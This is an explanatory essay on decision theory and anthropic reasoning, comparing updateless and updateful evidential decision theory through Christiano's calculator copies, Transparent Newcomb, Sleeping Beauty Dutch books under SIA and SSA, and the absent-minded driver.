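### Is a belief an input or an output?

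Christiano thinks an EDT agent never had a good reason to use updated beliefs to calculate expected utility, because the case for updating always rests on decisions. One kind of argument counts the observers in each possible world who would have seen what the agent saw. Another shows that someone who bets at the wrong odds can be made to lose money. In his view, these arguments constrain how an agent should bet, or perhaps what it should expect to see next, but neither establishes how much weight an impartial agent should give a hypothesis when it adds up utility over everyone affected.

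On this view, if "belief" means the odds at which an agent will bet, beliefs are outputs of the EDT calculation. Conditioning describes something that happens inside the sum, as when the marble agent's limit came out at 3:1. Christiano likewise treats causation as a useful description of how a good decision works. Considerations such as simplicity still help determine what goes into the sum, though this leaves open where the prior comes from. He concludes that the only reasonable version of EDT is updateless.

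The argument depends on what beliefs are for. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* gives it some support by classing the usual consistency arguments as "statics", meaning that they require an agent's credences at one time to fit together. That requirement alone doesn't tell the agent which of its credences to use in a decision. But beliefs can also be more or less accurate, which matters even to someone who never bets. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2025) appeals to both accuracy and betting losses to defend norms for how beliefs should change over time. He notes in *Dynamic rationality* that most philosophers he has talked to doubt that such norms exist.

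Updating makes credences more accurate on average in the calculator case. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). A copy that stays at 50% always scores 0.25. If every copy moves to 99% confidence in whatever its calculator shows, the average score across all copies, including the misled ones, is 0.0099. So Christiano's claim that updating has only a decision-theoretic basis is too strong.

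His practical conclusion still holds, however. An agent can be 99% confident of X when someone asks whether X is true, and still use 50% in a sum that already counts how many copies saw "true". The drawback is that its decision weights are no longer its beliefs. Anyone who thinks that expected utility must, by definition, use the agent's current credences will find this unacceptable and will want another response to the double count. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, rejects the ex ante standard itself because a person at different times is not a single decision-maker.

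### Knowledge that does not carry over

Nesov had explored a similar puzzle in *Counterfactual Calculation and Observational Knowledge* (2011). A student taking a test has to say whether the value of a complicated formula, Q, is even or odd. Both seem equally likely until the student's calculator, which is right 99% of the time, shows "even". The student writes that down. A powerful and trustworthy being then asks the student what it should write on the answer sheet in the situation where the calculator showed "odd" instead, replacing whatever the student would have written there.

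The updateless reply is "odd", although the obvious reply is "even". The student is 99% sure that Q is even, and Q is the same formula in both situations, so it can't be even in one and odd in the other.

To see why, suppose 100 students type the same formula into their calculators, and 99 of the calculators are right and one is wrong. The students who see "even" write "even" and also issue the command that determines the sheets of those who see "odd". The table gives the number of correct sheets.

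| | Q is even | Q is odd | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Command "even"** | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| **Command "odd"** | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The being carries out the command even if Q is odd and the student who gave it was the one with the faulty calculator. Since the being follows the same command whether Q is even or odd, the command is no evidence about Q. The best command is to go with the calculator display for each of the other sheets, because that display is evidence about Q.

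An updateful EDT agent that counts all 100 sheets gives the even column a weight of 99% and values both commands at 99, so it is indifferent between them. The observation raises its odds on "even" to 99:1, but the command decides only one sheet if Q is even and 99 if Q is odd, so the two effects cancel. In the calculator bet, the two effects reinforced each other, which squared the likelihood ratio.

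The verdict is no less strange if the student's own method is more reliable. Suppose the student reaches "even" by a process that fails once in a trillion uses, while the other situation has only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten. The updateless student still defers to the old calculator, because the updateless analysis considers every situation where the calculator might show "odd", weighted by the prior, and in most of those Q is odd. One can resist this verdict by holding Q's actual parity fixed and imagining that only the display changes, in which case "even" is almost certainly right.

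### Two buttons

So far, refusing to update has mostly served to prevent double counting of evidence. It can also require sacrifices when there is no double counting. Christiano imagines a person who is split into two copies, A and B, who will live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each has a button. If A presses hers, A loses 1 dollar and B gains 2 dollars. B's button does nothing.

While neither copy knows its letter, every version of EDT recommends pressing. Even a selfish copy expects to gain 50 cents, since it is equally likely to be the one that loses 1 dollar or the one that gains 2. After each copy sees its letter, an impartial A still presses, whether or not it has updated, because pressing raises the total by a dollar. A selfish A that has updated refuses, because it would only lose money. A selfish A that is updateless still presses, because it acts on the preferences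 it had before seeing the letter.

The letter is not evidence about how many copies exist or what their world is like, so there is no likelihood ratio to square. The two kinds of A differ in whether they care about a copy that saw something else, so Christiano calls this a question of values or identity. He adds that any two agents could gain by committing to value each other's welfare, and that A and B are unusually well placed to do so because they start out the same and a fair agreement between them is obvious.

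### Transparent Newcomb

Transparent Newcomb is a harder case, with no other copy of the agent. The agent can see into two boxes. The small box holds 1,000 dollars. The large box holds a million dollars if a predictor foresaw that the agent would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one full, and is empty otherwise. The agent sees the million.

An updateful EDT agent takes both boxes. It already knows that the million is there, so its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, and taking both brings 1,001,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000. For an updateless agent the prediction is still open. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that an agent facing an empty large box takes the small one. The policy of leaving the small box when the large one is full is worth

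$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 990{,}010$$

dollars, against 11,000 for the policy of taking both. So the updateless agent gives up 1,000 dollars that it can see.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends taking both boxes. He accepts that people who leave the small box usually end up richer, but denies that this makes their choice rational, because anyone who takes both is guaranteed 1,000 dollars more than they would have had by leaving the small one. The opposing view judges an agent by how much its way of deciding earns.

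An agent could avoid counting any evidence twice and still take both boxes. In the calculator bet, the agent doesn't know whether X is true, so copies of it might really be losing money. But a lone agent that sees a million dollars in the box knows the box is not empty. To leave the small box, it has to give weight to a possibility that its observation has ruled out. Christiano suspects that the word "exist" causes much of the trouble here. The predictor must somehow work out what the agent would do. If that process contains the same reasoning as the agent's, it isn't clear in what sense the other version of the agent doesn't exist.

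Updateful and updateless EDT disagree less in a large universe. Suppose an agent has many copies that face predictors of their own, and it cares about everyone's winnings. Its own box is full whatever it does, but its choice is evidence about how its copies respond to full boxes, and therefore about how many of them the predictors have rewarded. So an impartial updateful EDT agent leaves the small box, as an updateless agent would. The two theories still disagree when the agent has no copies or cares only about its own winnings.

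### Why a selfish agent may decline

What could persuade a selfish agent to act updatelessly after it has seen the million, or the letter A? *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) separates reasons that people often conflate. One is the value of committing in advance, but this gives someone who has made no commitment and already sees the full box no reason to leave the small one.

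Another reason to be updateless is that an agent may care about what happens in the worlds its observations have ruled out. This reason applies even to agents that never had a chance to commit, but it depends on a preference that a selfish agent may not have.

Another reason to leave the small box is that the agent may be in a simulation. If the predictor works by running one, the agent looking at the million might be the simulated one. Leaving the small box then loses no real money, and the real agent gets $999,000 more than it otherwise would. An agent that cares about its real counterpart should therefore leave the small box if it thinks the chance that it is simulated is above 0.1%. A purely selfish simulated agent, however, would not care about the real agent's million. The essay also points out that a predictor could simulate an agent that reasons in the same way but wants something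 different.

The last argument for adopting UDT is that every alternative has worse problems. According to the essay, most of the support for this argument comes from the difficulties of updateful theories that require an agent to reason about which observer it is.

Dai's formalism excludes the selfish agent. Its utility function ranges over complete histories of the world programs and stays fixed whatever the agent observes. An agent can therefore permanently favour copy A over copy B, but not "whichever copy I turn out to be". Dai has since listed this as an open problem, because people do seem to have such values.

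## Can double-updating be turned into a certain loss?

An agent that takes the calculator bet loses money on average, but the loss isn't certain, because every copy that bets wins a dollar if X is true. The agent's policy would be harder to defend if someone could guarantee it a loss by offering it several bets, each of which it would accept. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, or a diachronic Dutch book when the bets come at different times. Most of the literature on whether EDT agents are vulnerable to Dutch books is about Sleeping Beauty.

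### What Beauty should believe when she wakes

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes on Monday and, if a fair coin lands tails, again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday, so she never knows which day it is. Adam Elga's 2000 paper made the problem famous as a question about belief alone, namely how confident Beauty should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

Halfers answer 1/2, which was her credence before she went to sleep. They think she has learned nothing about the coin since then, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, only about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

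Thirders also have an argument about a single run. Suppose Beauty learns that it is Monday. The experimenters could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, so she should then give heads a credence of 1/2. This means "Monday and heads" and "Monday and tails" must have been equally likely before she learned the day. If the coin landed tails, she also has no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday. All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and the coin landed heads in only one of them, so her credence in heads on waking should be 1/3. Some halfers reply that she should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns it is Monday. Others keep it at 1/2 throughout and deny that learning the day works like ordinary updating.

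These answers follow from general rules for updating on one's own observations. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* writes the main ones as likelihood ratios. Take two possible worlds, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and some evidence $x$. Let $n_x(w)$ be the number of observers in world $w$ who have that evidence, and $n(w)$ the number of all observers there. An observer here is a person at a moment, so Beauty's two wakings count as two. The rules disagree about how much more likely "I observe $x$" is in $w_1$ than in $w_2$:

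$$\text{SIA:}\quad \frac{n_x(w_1)}{n_x(w_2)}$$

$$\text{Maximal-reference-class SSA:}\quad \frac{n_x(w_1)/n(w_1)}{n_x(w_2)/n(w_2)}$$

$$\text{Minimal-reference-class SSA:}\quad \frac{\mathbf{1}[n_x(w_1)>0]}{\mathbf{1}[n_x(w_2)>0]}$$

The self-indication assumption (SIA) favors worlds where more observers have one's evidence. The maximal version of the self-sampling assumption (maximal SSA) favors worlds where a larger share of observers have it, while minimal SSA only rules out worlds where nobody has it. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

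Let $w_1$ be the tails world and $w_2$ the heads world. When Beauty wakes, SIA gives a ratio of 2 to 1 in favor of tails, so she becomes a thirder. If the wakings are the only observers, everyone in either world has her evidence, so maximal SSA gives a ratio of 2/2 to 1/1, which is 1, and she remains a halfer. Minimal SSA also gives a ratio of 1. The table also shows what happens when she learns that it is Monday, and what each rule implies for an agent with many copies whose calculator shows "true".

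| | Heads, on waking | Heads, once she knows it is Monday | X, after "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SIA** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 99% |
| **Maximal SSA** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 99% |
| **Minimal SSA** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |

SIA and maximal SSA agree about the calculator because there are $N$ copies whether X is true or false, so the number of copies that see "true" is proportional to their share of the total. Minimal SSA leaves the probability of X at 50% because in a large universe someone sees "true" either way.

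Under maximal SSA, Beauty's credence in heads depends on how many other observers exist. If both worlds also contain 98 observers outside the experiment, her awakenings make up 2/100 of the reference class on tails and 1/99 on heads. The ratio of these shares is 1.98, so her credence in heads drops to about 0.336. An agent that follows maximal SSA is therefore almost a thirder in a well-populated world.

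### Briggs's bets

The philosopher Rachael Briggs found a Dutch book against an EDT agent who is a thirder. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* restates it with a small bonus, ε, that makes each bet slightly attractive. The bookmaker offers Beauty one bet on Sunday, before she goes to sleep, and a second bet every time she wakes.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Sunday** | 15 + 2ε | −15 + ε |
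| **Monday** | −20 + ε | 5 + ε |
| **Tuesday** | no bet | 5 + ε |
| **Total** | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

On Sunday she gives heads a credence of 1/2, so the first bet has an expected value of 3ε/2 dollars and she takes it. When she wakes, she gives heads a credence of 1/3. She also reasons that if the coin landed tails, she will accept the bet on both days or on neither, so accepting means winning twice. The second bet is therefore worth

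$$\tfrac13(-20+\varepsilon) + \tfrac23 \times 2(5+\varepsilon) = \tfrac53\varepsilon$$

She takes this bet too, and loses 5 − 3ε dollars however the coin landed. If ε is 10 cents, she values each bet at 15 to 17 cents but loses $4.70 overall.

This scheme works against her only if she counts the two wakings in both her credence and her winnings. A CDT thirder counts only one win of 5 + ε dollars on tails, so she values the waking bet at about −3.33 dollars and refuses it. An EDT halfer counts two wins but gives tails a credence of only 1/2, so she values the bet at about −5 dollars and also refuses it.

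The whole loss comes from the waking bet. Ex ante, accepting it at every waking is worth −5 + 3ε/2, because she loses about 20 on heads and wins about 10 on tails. The Sunday bet is almost exactly fair. It moves about 15 dollars from the tails case to the heads case, which turns an average loss of 5 into a loss of 5 in both cases.

A bookmaker can do much the same whenever an agent prefers an option that is worse ex ante. In the Left-or-Right example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, the EDT thirder chooses Right, which pays $2 per waking on tails, over Left, which pays $5 on heads and is better ex ante. Suppose that on Sunday she also takes an even bet that wins $4.50 on heads and loses $4.50 on tails. Overall, she gains $4.50 on heads and loses $0.50 on tails. If she had declined the bet and always chosen Left, she would have gained $5 on heads and nothing on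 tails, so she is $0.50 worse off whichever way the coin lands.

Beauty can make this mistake without impartial values. The copies in the calculator case had to care about one another's money, but Beauty's wakings share a bank account, so she only has to care about its balance after the experiment. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* also considers a myopic Beauty, whose only reward is chocolate she eats immediately and who cares about no other day. She would have no reason to count the other waking's winnings, and a myopic thirder would refuse the waking bet at Briggs's stakes.

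### The same trick with calculators

Briggs's method also works on Christiano's copies. Before any calculator shows an answer, a bookmaker offers every copy a bet that wins $5.50 if X is false and loses $5.40 if X is true. At a credence of 50% this is worth 5 cents, so all $N$ copies accept. Those that then see "true" also accept the original bet, which wins 1 dollar if X is true and loses 1,000 if it is false. Per copy, averaged over all of them, the results are:

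| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet before the display** | −5.40 | +5.50 |
| **Bet after "true"** | +0.99 | −10.00 |
| **Total** | −4.41 | −4.50 |

Double-updating can produce a certain loss without amnesia or any doubt about how many observers exist. The loss is certain only for the copies as a group, because if X is false, the many copies whose calculators correctly show "false" keep their $5.50 and never make the second bet. The certainty also depends on there being enough copies for the share of faulty calculators to be almost exactly 1%.

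### What counts as a fair trap

A Dutch book isn't evidence against an agent if the bookmaker wins by knowing more than the agent does. Christopher Hitchcock illustrated this problem with a pair of bets against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 dollars for a bet that pays 30 on heads. On Monday, she pays 20 dollars for a bet that pays 30 on tails, which seems worthwhile to someone who gives tails a credence of 2/3. She loses 5 dollars overall whether the coin lands heads or tails.

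But as Conitzer explains, Beauty is certain to lose only because something stops the bookmaker from repeating the second offer on Tuesday. If he made it at both wakings, she would gain 5 dollars on tails. If instead she knew that he made it only on Mondays, she could infer the day from the offer. She would then go back to a credence of 1/2 and refuse to pay 20 dollars for a bet worth 15.

Hitchcock's solution is to put the bookmaker to sleep too. The bookmaker wakes when Beauty wakes, forgets what she forgets and has to make the same offer every time. Briggs's bets satisfy this condition, and so do the calculator bets, provided each copy has its own bookmaker who sees only that copy's display.

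### How halfers lose as well

EDT halfers seemed to be safe from a certain loss. Hitchcock also has a Dutch book against halfers, in which Beauty pays 15 dollars on Sunday for a bet that returns 30 on tails, then at each waking pays 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. If she accepts every offer, she loses 5 dollars either way. A halfer who follows CDT considers each bet fair. An EDT halfer refuses the waking bet, because accepting it would win her 10 on heads but lose her 20 on tails over the two wakings. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position in this way, arguing that CDT is the wrong decision theory for the problem.

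Briggs went further and offered a proof that no Dutch book works against an EDT halfer. Conitzer noticed that the proof assumes Beauty has exactly the same information at every waking. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes a game in which her information differs between wakings. A three-sided coin lands on heads, tails or its edge, each with probability 1/3. Beauty wakes once in room 1 on heads, once in room 2 on tails, and once in each room on edge. At each waking she chooses Left or Right. Left pays 3 if the coin landed on heads or tails, and Right pays 2 if it landed on its edge.

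Always choosing Left is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2 ex ante, and always choosing Right is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. Suppose Beauty wakes in room 1. This rules out tails, so a halfer of the usual kind divides her credence equally between heads and edge. The rooms are otherwise alike, so she expects to make the same choice in both. She values Left at 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 and Right at 1/2 × 4 = 2, so she chooses Right.

This version does not work against followers of maximal SSA. Room 1 accounts for all the wakings on heads but only half of them on edge, so followers who wake there have credence 2/3 in heads and choose Left. Adding an idle waking, in a third room, to the heads and tails cases fixes the example. Every world then contains two wakings, so the different updating rules agree.

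Conitzer's Dutch book has this feature. Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she remembers nothing of Monday. Each time she wakes, she sees only the colour of her room. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second fair coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin lands on "opposite". She is offered no bet in the grey room. Each of the four possible sequences of rooms has a probability of 1/4, and the table shows her net winnings if she accepts every bet.

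| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunday** | 22 | −20 | −20 | 22 |
| **Monday** | −24 | 9 | 9 | −24 |
| **Tuesday** | no bet | 9 | 9 | no bet |
| **Total** | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet has an expected value of 1, so she accepts. Now suppose she wakes in a white room. Three of the four sequences contain a white room, and in each of them exactly one waking out of two is white. SIA and both versions of SSA therefore treat the three sequences equally, and Beauty's credence in "opposite" is 2/3 whether she is a halfer or a thirder. If she takes her choice in the white room as a sign of what she does in the black one, she values the bet at

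$$\tfrac23 \times 18 - \tfrac13 \times 24 = 4$$

and accepts. She accepts in the black room for the same reason, and loses 2 for certain. A CDT agent counts only the current bet, values it at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses. Ex ante, accepting in both rooms is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3.

Conitzer attributes the error to a biased selection of cases. When Beauty is in the white room, she counts what she would win in the black room if Monday's and Tuesday's colours were opposite. But her evidence has ruled out the black-then-grey sequence, the only one in which a bet in the black room loses.

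It is also the same error as in the calculator case. Waking in a white room at some point is certain if the second coin landed on "opposite" and has a probability of 1/2 if it landed on "grey". The observation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, and there are also twice as many bets on "opposite". Together these make Beauty willing to risk up to 36 to win 9, when the correct limit is 18. The bookmaker's stake of 24 is between these two limits.

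In the calculator case, a link to agents who had seen the opposite answer brought the limit back down to the correct figure, but here the link causes the error. The two cases differ in what the other agents bet on. The copies that saw "false" bet against X, so they would lose in the case the agent thought likely. Beauty makes the same bet in both rooms, because a white room and a black room are both evidence for "opposite", so counting the other room makes a bad bet look better.

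A milder updating rule doesn't help. In the white room, minimal SSA changes Beauty's credences only by eliminating the black-then-grey sequence, but that is enough to make her accept. Under updateless EDT, she keeps all four sequences in the sum, gets −3 and refuses.

### Two Beauties with one bank account

Conitzer also gives a version without amnesia, in which two people, White and Black, want to maximise the balance of a joint account and can't communicate. With probability 1/4 the experimenters wake only White, with probability 1/4 only Black, and with probability 1/2 both at once, in separate rooms. On Sunday, each can pay 10 for a bet that returns 21 if only one of them wakes. Anyone who wakes can then pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if both do.

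Suppose they accept every offer. If only one wakes, the account gains 11 + 11 on the Sunday bets and loses 24 on the other bet, for a total of −2. If both wake, it loses 10 + 10 on the Sunday bets and gains 9 + 9 on the other two, again for a total of −2.

When White wakes, she can rule out the case in which only Black wakes. The remaining cases had probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2, so her credence that Black is also awake rises to 2/3. Assuming Black will choose as she does, she values the waking bet at +4, as the single Beauty did, and accepts it.

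White has lost no memories and knows both who she is and what day it is. She has only updated on having woken, which she gave a probability of 3/4 on Sunday. If she follows maximal SSA and counts only people who wake as observers, her credence instead stays at 1/2 and she refuses, but she can still be made to lose in the version with a grey room.

This version is quite close to the calculator case, since it has separate agents with a shared goal who receive ordinary evidence. But it needs only two agents, and they have not seen the same thing.

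### Do agents with different information decide alike?

The Dutch book against halfers works only if Beauty treats her choice in a white room as evidence of her choice in a black room, even though she can tell the rooms apart. If she instead held that a choice is evidence only about choices made with exactly the same information, the bet would be worth −2 to her and she would refuse it.

Conitzer finds this escape implausible. If we see Kim being kind to someone standing on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of some relevant difference between the two sides. We could suppose there is such a difference between the rooms, for example that a brain scan has shown that Beauty uses entirely separate parts of her brain to decide in white rooms and in black ones. But we could just as easily suppose that the scan found that colour has no effect on her decisions.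 The argument needs to work in only one of these cases to show that EDT has a problem.

The link doesn't have to be strong, either. Let $q$ be the amount by which accepting in one room raises the probability of accepting in the other. The waking bet is then worth

$$\tfrac23(9 + 9q) - 8 = 6q - 2$$

to Beauty, so she accepts whenever $q$ is above one third.

Some formal work does assume there is no link. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies EDT agents who suppose that if they chose differently now, they would make the same change wherever they have the same information, but nowhere else. This is a legitimate way to define a solution to a game, but it is harder to defend as advice to an EDT agent. EDT requires the agent to take account of whatever its act is evidence for, and defining a solution doesn't determine what that is. If Beauty does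 decide the same way in both rooms, ignoring the link would mean ignoring evidence.

### When nobody is trying to exploit the agent

A certain loss requires two bets chosen to fit together. Few agents will ever meet a bookmaker who offers both, so most may never face such a loss. But the second bet alone is enough to make them lose on average, and someone could offer it without bad intentions.

In one example, many farmers are deciding whether to plant a new variety of seed, which is equally likely to work everywhere or fail everywhere. Each farmer has a soil test that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and the supplier sells only to those whose test was favourable. Planting gains 1 if the seed works and loses 50 if it fails. Farmers with a favourable test should plant only if the possible loss is below 9. But if they decide alike, care about the total harvest and follow updateful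 EDT, they will accept any possible loss below 81, so they all plant. Before the tests, the expected loss from this policy is 2.05 per farmer, counting those who can't buy the seed.

Repetition can make a loss of this kind almost certain. Suppose Beauty goes through 1,000 experiments, each with a new coin toss, and is offered only Briggs's waking bet. Ignoring ε, she loses 20 dollars on each heads and gains 10 on each tails. Her expected total is −5,000 dollars, with a standard deviation of about 474, so she has practically no chance of finishing ahead. An agent that makes only one such decision might be lucky, and the case against its choice depends on accepting the ex ante standard.

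Conitzer points out that Beauty would still accept the bets if the bookmaker explained his whole plan on Sunday, so ignorance of the plan doesn't explain her loss. The argument is less secure for two people than for one, because rational people can reach an outcome that they would all like to avoid, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But White and Black, unlike the prisoners, have exactly the same preferences. Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the argument even for one person. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, he argues that Beauty's vulnerability to Dutch books doesn't show that she is irrational, at least if she is a halfer. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* also rejects that inference, on the grounds that she no longer occupies the ex ante perspective when she wakes.

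Even if the loss shows that the agent has made a mistake, it doesn't show which part of the agent's reasoning is wrong. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* gives an example in which having a false belief is profitable. Beauty wakes three times, with no memory of the other wakings, and presses Left or Right each time. The payoffs depend on a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. On heads, she gets 200 dollars if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and 100 if three times. On tails, she gets 100 dollars for each press of Left.

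Suppose Beauty follows CDT and assumes that her other two choices match each other. On heads, pressing Right this time gains her 100 dollars whatever those choices are, so she presses it every time and averages 99 dollars. If she wrongly believed that tails was 99% likely, she would press Left every time and average 201 dollars, but the higher average would not make that belief rational.

Briggs's bets therefore can't show whether the EDT thirder should give up her credence of 1/3 or her way of counting correlated choices. In the coloured-rooms case, Conitzer blames EDT because halfers and thirders agree on the credences, and a CDT agent with those credences refuses the bet. Someone who shares Christiano's view can accept the credences as beliefs but still object to using them in the sum, because an EDT agent that weights the four sequences by their prior probabilities also refuses the bet.

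## Which pairings of belief and decision rule lead to the best plan made in advance?

The EDT thirder who loses money on Briggs's bets counts her wakings twice, once in her beliefs and once through her correlated choices. She could leave the wakings out of her beliefs, which would make her an EDT halfer, or ignore the correlation between her choices, which would make her a CDT thirder. In simple cases, either change makes her bet as she would have wanted to in advance.

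### Counting the copies once

Suppose an agent can accept a bet after making some observation. Let $P(w)$ be the prior probability of a possible world $w$, $n(w)$ the number of agents there who have made the observation and can bet, and $v(w)$ what each bet pays there. Ex ante, the policy of accepting is worth

$$\sum_w P(w)\,n(w)\,v(w)$$

CDT with SIA and EDT with minimal SSA both accept exactly the bets that are good ex ante, because each agent's sum is the ex ante sum multiplied by a positive constant. Both sums include the factor $n(w)$ once. With CDT and SIA, the factor comes from the agent's beliefs, because SIA favors worlds with more agents who have made the observation, and the agent then counts only its own bet. With EDT and minimal SSA, the agent keeps the prior odds between all worlds where someone has made the observation, and the factor comes from its choice, because it counts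 every copy's bet. The sum for EDT with SIA includes the factor twice, as $n(w)^2$, and the sum for CDT with minimal SSA omits it.

The table applies the four pairings to two bets. In the first, Beauty wins a prize if the coin landed heads and loses $1 at each waking if it landed tails. The second is the calculator bet with many copies.

| | Smallest heads prize Beauty accepts | Most an agent risks on X to win 1 dollar | Times it counts the copies |
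|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT with minimal SSA** | 1 dollar | 1 dollar | 0 |
| **CDT with SIA** | 2 dollars | 99 dollars | 1 |
| **EDT with minimal SSA** | 2 dollars | 99 dollars | 1 |
| **EDT with SIA** | 4 dollars | 9,801 dollars | 2 |

The result depends on which version of SSA the agent uses. An EDT agent that uses maximal SSA handles Beauty's bet correctly, but it still risks up to 9,801 dollars in the calculator case, because maximal SSA agrees with SIA there.

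The two middle rows recommend the same acts, so an observer couldn't tell from Beauty's bets which pairing she follows. Armstrong (2017) makes this point about SSA and SIA in general in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Schwarz raises the possibility that the right belief may even depend on the right decision rule, in a version of the puzzle where Beauty's way of updating is itself a choice.

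### The absent-minded driver

The formula above assumes that the payoffs of the bets add up. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, study a case in which one choice affects what the next is worth. A driver takes the highway home from a bar. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

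If he has to plan a single act for both intersections, he should continue, which gets him to the motel. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability $p$ at each intersection, his expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

which is highest at $p$ = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Will he still want to follow this plan when he reaches an intersection? If he follows it, he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two thirds of the time. Under generalised thirding, which extends the thirder's rule to such cases, his credence in being at each intersection is proportional to how often he would be there over many trips, so he is 3/5 confident that he is at the first.

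Suppose he follows CDT and treats his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed. Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing from the first intersection gives him a 1/3 chance of 4 and a 2/3 chance of 1, which averages 2. Continuing from the second gives him 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, so he is indifferent and has no reason to abandon the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes this test, in any problem where one agent makes several decisions and may forget things in between. The reason is easiest to see by repeating the calculation for an arbitrary $p$. For a CDT driver with these beliefs, the advantage of continuing over exiting is

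$$\frac{4 - 6p}{1 + p}$$

The numerator is the slope of $4p - 3p^2$, which measures how much a small increase in $p$ would improve the plan. The denominator is the average number of intersections he reaches. He therefore wants to continue more often exactly when a slightly higher $p$ would have made a better plan. At the best plan the slope is zero, so he is indifferent.

The driver can also count his choice at the second intersection twice. Suppose he keeps his credence of 3/5 but assumes he will make the same decision at any later intersection. He then wants to continue with probability 1/3. He has counted the second choice once as the later choice of a driver who is now at the first intersection, and again as the present choice of a driver who is already at the second. Exiting is better at the second intersection, so counting that choice twice makes him exit too often. The only plan he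 would stick to is continuing with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the best plan.

A CDT halfer makes the opposite mistake. Under the best plan, he is 2/3 confident of being at the first intersection. This gives continuing an expected value of 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would continue more often than he planned.

Game theorists argued about which of these drivers reasons correctly. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, report that most replies to their first paper arrived at an exit probability of 1/3, though for different reasons. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that a driver at one intersection can determine only what he does there. Piccione and Rubinstein thought this assumption reasonable but not compulsory. They asked, as an EDT agent would, why the driver should treat a change of mind as no evidence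 about his later behaviour when he will face identical circumstances.

### Halving with evidential decision theory

The driver can accept that his choices at the two intersections are correlated and still follow the best plan, provided he changes his beliefs. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld shows how in a comment on the essay *CDT=EDT=UDT*. The driver gives each complete trip the probability it has under his plan, then divides that probability equally among the intersections on that trip. For example, the trip on which he continues and then exits has probability $p(1-p)$, so each of its two intersections gets half of that. An EDT driver assigns the same payoff to both intersections on a trip, because he does the same thing at each. When he computes his expected payoff, the shares for each trip add up to that trip's full probability, so he gets $4p - 3p^2$ again.

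This rule, called generalised double halving, is the same as minimal SSA. In a 2022 working paper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended the result to agents that face several kinds of decision. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* restates the extended result and gives a proof.

If an agent's behaviour is fixed everywhere except in one kind of decision, which it recognises by having information $I$, then its act there cannot change the probability that it will ever have $I$, since it must have $I$ before it can act on it. Learning that it has $I$ therefore removes the histories in which it never has $I$ and divides the probabilities of the rest by a constant. The removed histories contribute the same amount to expected utility whatever the agent would do given $I$, so it ranks its acts the same way after learning $I$ as it did ex ante.

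The result depends on two conditions:

- Agents choose alike if and only if they have the same information. If copies with the same information chose independently, an EDT agent would count only its own bet, and with minimal SSA it would risk no more than 1 dollar on the calculator. If agents with different information also chose alike, it could fall for Conitzer's Dutch book with the coloured rooms.
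- The agent cares equally about all the copies. An agent that wanted only its own winnings would again stop at 1 dollar, although 99 dollars would be the right limit for it too.

So halving protects EDT agents only if the agents they are correlated with are exactly the ones who share their evidence. That is a strong assumption in a large universe with many slightly different reasoners.

### Why an equilibrium can be a bad plan

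Both results show that an agent with the right beliefs would stick to the best plan, but not that it would find that plan. A plan is an equilibrium if the agent has no reason to depart from it at any decision, assuming that the agent otherwise follows the plan. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, every best plan is an equilibrium for EDT with generalised double halving, and every such equilibrium is also one for CDT with generalised thirding, but neither converse holds.

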